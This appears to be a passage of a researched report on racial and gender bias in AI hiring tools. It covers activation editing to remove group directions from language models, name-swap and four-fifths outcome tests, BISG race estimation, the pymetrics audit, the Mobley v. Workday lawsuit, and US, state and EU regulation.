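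It is less certain that realistic context produces large gaps in current models. The commercial models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now well over a year old, and the prompts they used mostly lacked a detailed job description, which might have given the models a better basis for a decision. *Minimal But Conditional* tested newer models and found near-zero gaps, even when the prompt included language about cultural fit. The older result is a good reason to test the exact prompt an employer uses, but it does not predict what that test will find.

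### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the open models from using the information at all. Their method, affine concept editing, moves every activation along a group direction to the midpoint between the two groups and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

To find the direction for race at a given layer, the researchers took the difference between the model's average activations for invented decision scenarios about Black and White people. They divided each entry of the result by that entry's standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely for other reasons would not dominate. Rescaling the result to a length of 1 gives the direction *u*. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two groups' averages, the midpoint on the line is

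*b* = ½ (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*),

and the edit replaces each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

The part in brackets is the activation's distance from the midpoint along the line, which the edit subtracts. The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

Here is an example in which each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, both with a standard deviation of 1. One group's average activation is (5, 5) and the other's is (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The first group's average lies at 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along *u* and the second group's at 2, so the midpoint *b* is 4.5.

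Suppose an applicant's activation is (6, 2). Its position along *u* is 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.2, which is 0.7 past the midpoint of 4.5 on the first group's side. The edit subtracts 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.42, 0.56) and leaves (5.58, 1.44), whose position is 4.5. An applicant from the other group would also end up at 4.5. The two applicants could still differ in the direction at right angles to *u*, which might carry information about their skills.

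A cruder method, ablation, moves every activation to zero on the line instead of to the midpoint. In the example, that would change (6, 2) to (2.88, −2.16), far from where either group normally lies. Later layers would then receive numbers unlike those they processed in training. In early trials, ablation worked in Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers chose the midpoint.

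The edit reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point in most conditions and less than 2.5 points in all. It worked on real CVs and company descriptions, even though the directions came from short invented scenarios. Nguyen and Tan's edit, by contrast, failed when the format changed.

Editing the model also worked on leakage, where details other than the name reveal race. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. Leaving out names did not prevent this preference, but editing the race direction greatly reduced it. The preference alone does not prove that the models were inferring race, because the colleges also differ in prestige and location. However, the edit used a direction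 derived from other texts about race, so its effect makes that explanation more likely.

**The cost varied by model.** The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Model | Correct before the edit (%) | Correct after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 |
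| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 |

The loss was negligible in two models and almost four points in the smallest. In conditions where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 points. Neither measure shows whether the edited models still chose the better applicants. A model could accept the same number of applicants but different ones, and knowledge of school subjects is only loosely related to reading a CV. A more useful check would compare how well the model separates strong from weak applicants before and after the edit.

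The method also covers only two racial groups and two genders, and every other distinction that matters, such as age or caste, needs its own direction. Because the method removes only the average difference along one line at each layer, a model could still recover the group from a more complicated pattern. The results suggest that this seldom mattered in these tests, but it might matter in a model that spreads information about race over many features.

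The edit also requires access to a model's activations. An employer who runs an open model can apply it, but one who sends CVs to a commercial service cannot unless the provider offers it. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models that are now at least a generation old, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones.

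## Tests on real applicants, and the law

Unlike a name-swap test, an outcome test compares the rates at which a system selected real applicants from different groups. American regulators have used outcome tests since long before language models existed. An employer whose software passes every name-swap test can still fail an outcome test.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

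Suppose an employer's software advances 100 of 200 White applicants and 45 of 120 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the software fails. If it had advanced three more Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.8.

Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance, so auditors often add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues use

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

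where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example *z* is about 2.17, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the employer had advanced 20 of 40 White applicants and 9 of 24 Black ones, the ratio would still be 0.75, but *z* would be only 0.97.

Failing the rule does not make a procedure illegal. It can justify an investigation, and the employer can still defend the procedure.

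### How the two tests can disagree

A program could ignore names and reject anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history. It would pass the name-swap test, because changing Greg to Emily on a CV wouldn't change the result. But if 60% of men and 42% of women had no such gap, women would pass at 0.70 times the rate of men, and the program would fail the outcome test.

Suppose a program advances a quarter of applicants with distinctively Black first names and half of everyone else. It fails a name-swap test badly. But most Black Americans don't have such names. If 18.9% of the employer's Black applicants have them, as in Gaddis's New York birth records, about 45% of Black applicants advance, compared with 50% of White applicants (ignoring the few White applicants with such names). The ratio is 0.9, so the program passes the outcome test even though it halves some people's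 chances because of their names.

An outcome test does not hold qualifications constant, so differences in them can also hide a name effect. If a company's Black applicants were better qualified on average, a penalty for their names might make the two groups' selection rates equal. Symmetric instability also leaves the ratio of selection rates unchanged.

### Estimating race from a surname and a neighbourhood

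An outcome test requires information about each applicant's group, which many applicants don't give. Auditors sometimes infer missing data on race from applicants' names. They are then using the name to measure bias, and the screening model may never have received it.

The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), extends the Bayes calculation for a single name by adding the applicant's address. For race *r*, surname *s* and neighbourhood *g*,

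P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) P(*g* | *r*′),

where the sum runs over every race *r*′. The term P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with the surname who belong to that race, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the country's members of that race who live in the neighbourhood. Both come from the census.

An applicant called Jackson has a surname whose bearers were 53% Black, 42% White and 5% other in the 2000 census. If she lives in a neighbourhood with 1 in every 100,000 Black Americans, 4 in every 100,000 White Americans and 2 in every 100,000 others, multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood figure gives 0.53, 1.68 and 0.10, which add up to 2.31. The probability that she is Black is 0.53 / 2.31, or about 23%. If the neighbourhood instead had 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans, with the figure for others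 unchanged, the probability would be 86%.

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true because immigrants from one country often live near each other. It also works much better for Hispanic people than for Black people, whose surnames are less distinctive and whose estimates therefore depend heavily on address. A Black applicant named Jackson in a mostly White suburb will usually count as White. A surname taken at marriage can also make the estimate wrong.

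Such errors can change the result of an audit. Suppose a program selects 50% of White applicants and 38% of Black ones, a true ratio of 0.76. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are White, and a tenth of those labelled White are Black, the labelled groups will have selection rates of about 40.4% and 48.8%. The measured ratio rises to 0.83, and the program passes. This assumes the errors are unrelated to who gets selected. If Black applicants in mostly White suburbs have better-funded schools and do better than other Black applicants, labelling them White could instead make the gap look too large. Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one race, but this doesn't remove the problem.

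BISG is therefore easier to defend for estimates across many thousands of applicants than for a single vacancy, and it is a poor basis for claims about one person. Gautam and colleagues would reject its use for both groups and individuals.

### Game scores instead of CVs

Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants reported themselves, rather than inferring it. Their study is the largest outcome test of a commercial screening system so far. The supplier, pymetrics, gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022.

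Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in a job played from how random people in its database played. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. The researchers treat this as a rejection, because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to read those that were not recommended.

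In earlier research, pymetrics pooled every application and found no disparity large enough to cause concern. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but not when they examined each position separately, the approach used in the federal guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

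| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled (%) | Pooled selection-rate ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 56.8 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| Asian | 53.3 | 0.91 | 5.3 |
| Black | 52.5 | 0.90 | 10.6 |

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact.

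Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes how pooling can hide bias when a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rejects them for finance jobs, because the two patterns cancel out. Very few positions in the table had adverse impact on White applicants, so averaging probably hid bias mainly by diluting large gaps at some positions with small gaps at many others.

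The position-level figures also have weaknesses. About 60% of applicants did not report a race, and the researchers excluded any position where fewer than 30 members of a group had done so. They expect this to make them undercount the problem. However, they also compared each group with whichever group did best at that position, which makes overcounting more likely. The best of several groups often did best partly by chance, so chance gaps will be more common than the significance test assumes. The correction for multiple tests reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

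The study also measured repeated rejection. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. The study used a more careful baseline, based on the actual rejection rate at each position, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

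Part of the cause is that employers at different companies sometimes shared a model, which happened with 42 of them, and that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. To see whether some people would fail everywhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But when the researchers simulated people applying only to jobs like those they had already sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of failing at all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

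For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Kline and colleagues and found that rejections across its 108 companies looked independent. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant will be rejected repeatedly even if every employer decides separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they could not tell how much of the excess it explains.

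These models scored games and received no names, so a name-swap test would have found no gap, even at the positions where the Black selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest rate. The same would be true of any tool that discards the name before scoring. The study did not test how language models respond to names, and its disparities may be larger or smaller than those of software that reads CVs.

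### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. **Disparate impact** means using, without adequate justification, a neutral-looking requirement that disadvantages one group more than others.

The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance, and both requirements excluded more Black workers than White ones. The Court held that the company could be liable even if it had not intended to discriminate. Congress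 added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

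A model that marks down Lakisha Washington because it associates her name with Black women looks most like disparate treatment. Title VII forbids decisions made "because of" race, and a name-swap test gives good evidence of whether race caused a decision. An employer cannot defend the decision by showing that the association is accurate on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions just because women live longer as a group.

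Disparate treatment normally requires a discriminatory motive, which is hard to prove when an employer bought the software and may not have known that it reacted to names. Courts have not settled whose motive counts when the distinction comes from a model. An employer who saw the test results and kept using the model would be in a much weaker position.

If the model is instead responding to social class or an unusual spelling, a disparate impact claim may fit better. The employer would struggle to show that a name has anything to do with the job, and removing names is an obvious alternative. But the applicant would first have to show a disparity among real applicants, and a small name effect may not produce a detectable one.

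The law also protects White applicants and men. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. Many of the newer models slightly favour women or Black-coded names, and an employer using one cannot assume that this bias is lawful.

### The Workday case

The best-known American lawsuit over AI screening is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after companies using the software rejected him more than 100 times. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him, each alleging that they were rejected for nearly all of the hundreds of jobs they had applied for, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District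 of California.

That order, from May 2025, let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court found the applicants shared a sufficient common question, which was whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations are too different for a single case.

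Workday then disputed whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, claim disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that the law does not. The California court allowed the claims. On 6 July 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to the docket summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

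Lin had ruled on 22 June that claims under California law could also proceed, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she also let a claim proceed that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

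None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. The lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a motion to dismiss tests only whether the applicants would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true.

The case depends mainly on outcomes rather than names. A name-swap test that found no effect would not disprove the age claim, because the dates on a CV reveal the applicant's age. On 1 June the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data. The applicants therefore cannot demand it, and the public may learn less from the lawsuit than expected.

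### Federal policy on disparate impact

While that private lawsuit continues, the federal government is withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department went further in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a formal opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

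The opinion argues that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. An employer who fears liability for unequal results may discard a fair test, as New Haven did when White firefighters outscored others on a promotion exam. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore treats disparate impact as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones.

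Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined, and neglects how the majority resolved the conflict. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the central question for any screening device, including an AI one, is whether it measures what the job requires.

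The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts or repeal the 1991 statute, so applicants can still sue. Its practical effects are nevertheless growing:

- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the 1978 guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, and the law firm NT Lakis considers its impact on private employers limited.
- The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The rescission appears still to be pending.
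- In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring employers to file reports on the demographics of their workforces, which would leave less official data for outcome tests.

The opinion treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, a company that tries to make its model fairer by retraining it until its selection-rate ratio rises above 0.8 could be breaking the law. Stopping a model from reacting to names is easier to defend, because it means treating applications the same when only the name differs.

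### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and a new audit each year. The employer must publish a summary with selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an audit for age bias.

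The city does not allow auditors to infer applicants' race or sex from names or addresses for these calculations. Auditors must use the race and sex that real applicants reported or, if there is too little of that data, test data. The summary must explain where any test data came from. This rule prevents the errors of methods such as BISG, but a tool can look fair when many applicants have left the questions about race and sex blank.

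A vendor may pool data from several employers for its audit. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's guidance does not distinguish between a pooled ratio and one for each position, even though pooling hid the disparities in the pymetrics data. They also cite research showing that employers can easily avoid the law because it lets them judge whether their own tools are covered.

Several states have written rules of their own, and these generally regulate discriminatory effects more directly:

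- **Illinois** has, since January 2026, prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for them. Employers must tell people when they use AI in these decisions.
- **California** applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated systems in October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and whether they tested for bias can matter in their defence.
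- **Colorado** passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it could take effect.

These rules do not depend on Title VII, so the change in federal policy does not remove them. A national employer may still be liable in Illinois for a disparity that the EEOC is unlikely to pursue.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Employers' duties will include monitoring the system and telling applicants that they are using it. The Act doesn't set a four-fifths rule or require a name-swap test.

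These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date that many articles still give. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

European employers seldom record applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law treats that information as especially sensitive, so outcome tests for race are harder to run in Europe than in the United States. The AI Act permits suppliers to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A name-swap test with invented applicants needs no sensitive data about real people, so it may be easier for a European employer to run, but it cannot reveal disparities caused by anything on the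 CV other than the name.
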